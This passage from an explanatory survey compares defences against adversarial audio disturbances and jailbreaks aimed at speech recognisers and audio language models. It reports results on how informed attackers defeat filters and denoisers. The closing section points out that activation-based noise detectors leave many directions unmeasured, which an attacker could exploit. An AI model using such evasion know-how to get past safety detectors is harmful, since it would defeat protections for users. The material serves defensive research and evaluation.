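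WaveGuard doesn't alter the recording that the recogniser uses, so its only drawbacks on ordinary audio are false alarms and the need for a second transcription. For most attacks aimed at a specific phrase, Hussain and colleagues could detect nearly all the altered recordings without a false alarm. But they tested only 100 unaltered recordings, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

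The check would probably raise more false alarms with an audio language model, whose answers can change even when only silence is added to the audio. Background noise would also make the transcripts of unaltered recordings less stable.

### Adding noise and removing it again

AudioPure, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced, cleans the recording. It first adds random noise z to the waveform x:

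$$x' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$$

The number ᾱ is slightly below 1 and falls with each step of added noise. The random noise masks the faint disturbance, and a diffusion model then removes both over the same number of steps. When such models are used to remove ordinary noise, they can replace words with plausible ones that were never spoken. The task here was easier because each recording contained one of only ten spoken digits.

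With AudioPure at its default of three steps, accuracy on unaltered recordings fell from 100% to 97%. Against an informed attacker, the classifier scored 84% with AudioPure and 1% without it. Smoothing, filtering and lowering the sampling rate also left it at 1%. Training the classifier on altered recordings (adversarial training) gave 71%. When the attacker could only send queries to the system, however, adversarial training did better than AudioPure, scoring 92% against 86%.

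The next table shows how the best number of steps depends on the strength of the disturbance. The figures are accuracy in percent under a shorter version of the informed attack.

| Largest change to a sample | No treatment | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 0 | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

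One cleaning step is enough against the weakest attack but useless against the strongest. Ten steps work about equally well at every strength, but they also destroy part of the speech. An engineer who doesn't know how strong the attack will be has to choose between losing some of the speech and being unprotected against strong attacks.

These results are for particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Cleaning is also likely to reduce accuracy on ordinary audio more for free-form speech than for ten spoken digits, judging by how SAM-Audio worsened Whisper's transcripts.

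### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. The program makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer wins. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning answer has a probability p above one half, no disturbance smaller than the certified radius R can change the winner:

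$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For a 90% majority, this point is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so with σ = 0.01 the radius is 0.01 × 1.28 = 0.0128.

The formula follows from the worst case. A disturbance of size d shifts the distribution of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, which can reduce the majority to no less than Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.0064, the majority is still at least 74%. At d = 0.0128, it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

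This version of the formula treats all the losing answers as one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a fuller version uses the runner-up's share and can give a larger radius. If the runner-up has only 5%, the radius in the example rises to 0.0146.

The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared samples, so the radius applies to the total change across the whole recording. For a one-second clip with 16,000 samples, a disturbance of size 0.0128 spread evenly changes each sample by about 0.0001. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, the disturbance is 60 dB below the speech. Turning up the volume of the same clip by 1% changes it by about ten times the radius.

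*RRISE* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any disturbance within the radius, whatever its source, so it covers an attacker who knows everything about the system. But it doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is right, and it applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the model. It also doesn't cover echo, clipping or street noise unless the total change is smaller than the radius.

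In practice, the program has to estimate p, which leaves a small chance of error. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies give the same answer and the program allows a 0.1% chance of overestimating p, it has to use about 89% instead of 90%, which shrinks the radius to about 0.0123.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a classifier of single-word commands with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 copies. The classifier was correct with a radius above zero on 92.65% of the clips. The median radius was 0.032, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at this noise level, even if every copy gives the same answer. The team had scaled the speech to an amplitude of 1, so this radius was 72 dB below the speech. They therefore recommend reporting the radius relative to the loudness of the speech. They also point out that adding noise to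 a spectrogram certifies robustness to changes in the spectrogram, which can't be converted directly into changes to the waveform.

A larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.5 and a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy. The system gave a certified correct answer for 45% of the recordings at a radius of zero, 40% at 0.25 and 13% at 1.5. The ordinary version of AudioPure answered 84% correctly when an informed attacker could make changes of up to 0.253, but it has no guarantee.

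Smoothing is also hard to apply to an audio language model. Votes are easy to count for multiple-choice questions but harder to count for open-ended ones, because two correct answers can use different words. Voting can also be slow, since 10,000 runs at one second each take nearly three hours. *RRISE* reduces this time by training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote.

### Repairing activations

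Djanibekov and colleagues tried to undo the effect of the alterations inside Qwen2-Audio. They compared the model's activations for clean and altered versions of the same request and ranked the individual values, called neurons, by how much they changed. Their main method, activation patching, replaces the values of the most affected neurons with those from the clean recording. Unlike SEEN, it needs both the clean and altered versions of the recording.

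A deployed system has no clean recording, so it would have to take the replacement values from a denoised version of its input. The team produced this version with noisereduce's spectral gate. The table compares patching with simpler defences. The response score is a judging model's rating, from 1 to 10, of answers to ordinary questions.

| Defence | Attacks blocked (%) | Response score | WER on clean speech (%) |
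|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Weak white noise | 97.6 | 5.96 | 7.25 |
| Denoiser alone | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language backbone | 96.3 | 6.80 | 3.15 |

Patching the language backbone barely reduced performance on ordinary questions. But the team measured the share of blocked attacks using values from the true clean recording, and the table's other two columns using values from the denoised one. The table therefore doesn't show how many attacks are blocked by the deployable version, which has only the denoised recording. The system must also run the model three times.

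The denoiser's result is surprising, given how badly noisereduce did on ordinary noise in RSA-Bench. A deliberately chosen disturbance depends on exact sample values, so even a crude filter can disrupt it. The scoring method may also inflate the result, because it looks for certain phrases in the reply and, as Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge, can count a meaningless reply as a successful defence.

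The attacker in this test had full access to the model but computed the disturbances without any defence in place. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that success against such a capable attacker makes tests against weaker ones unnecessary. However, they report no test against an attacker who knew about the patching or the denoiser. In both WaveGuard and AudioPure, simple filters failed against attackers who knew about them.

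### Adding a protective signal

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the attacker's method for defense. It trains a fixed pattern that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and adds it to the spectrogram of every recording. To protect ordinary speech, it calculates how strongly each of the 128 mel bands affects refusals and transcription. It normally limits the pattern to the 48 bands with the largest effect on refusals relative to their effect on transcription.

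Averaged over six kinds of attack and four models, the defence cut the success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. It worked best against added disturbances, reducing the success rate of one such attack, which the team had not used in training, from 29.3% to 1.9%. For persuasive wording in ordinary synthetic speech, the rate fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%.

The effect on ordinary audio varied by model. Qwen2-Audio's WER rose from 6.85% to 8.70%, and would have risen to 26.85% if the pattern had used all the bands. Lyra-Base's WER fell from 9.03% to 7.87%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the team used all 128 bands because fewer gave too little protection, and the model's response score fell from 7.26 to 6.02 out of 10.

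Jin and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who recomputed the disturbance with ALMGuard's protective pattern in place. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 78.1% of the time on LLaMA-Omni. ALMGuard cut this to 2.9% when the attacker was uninformed. For the informed attacker, the paper reports a reduction of 11.9%. The attack still succeeded about two thirds of the time, whether that figure means percentage points or a relative change. The five other defences tested did worse, with the attack succeeding more than 70% of the time.

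### Can activations reveal a deliberate disturbance?

Later defences also work inside the model. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a jailbreak succeeds, activations in the middle layers still carry information about the request's risk, but the later layers fail to turn it into a refusal. Its system uses these activations to switch on extra safety components only for risky requests. Across six models and three benchmarks, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly. *SARSteer* shifts activations toward refusal, and reports that steering methods made for text models fail on audio because the activations differ too much.

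The gate in *AEGIS* detects harmful requests rather than noise. It might not react to a disturbance that changes "turn the alarm on" to "turn the alarm off", because both requests are harmless in themselves.

The tests of SEE and of the noise detectors based on Whisper's activations included no deliberate disturbances, so it is unknown how well these detectors would work against them.

Good results on ambient noise don't show whether cleaning works on audio that was altered on purpose. SEE measures at most 50 noise directions per layer, all found with ambient recordings. Each activation has 1,280 numbers, so at least 1,230 other directions remain, and an informed attacker could look for a disturbance that acts mainly through those. SEEN would miss such a disturbance too.

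A convincing test would give the attacker full access to the detector and measure how loud a disturbance must be to change the model's answer without raising an alarm. It would also count false alarms on ordinary noisy recordings. Shared benchmarks such as *JALMBench*, which covers 12 models, eight attack methods and five defences, make defences easier to compare, but a fixed set of recordings doesn't include attacks adapted to a new detector. Luo and colleagues conclude in their survey of audio language models that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.
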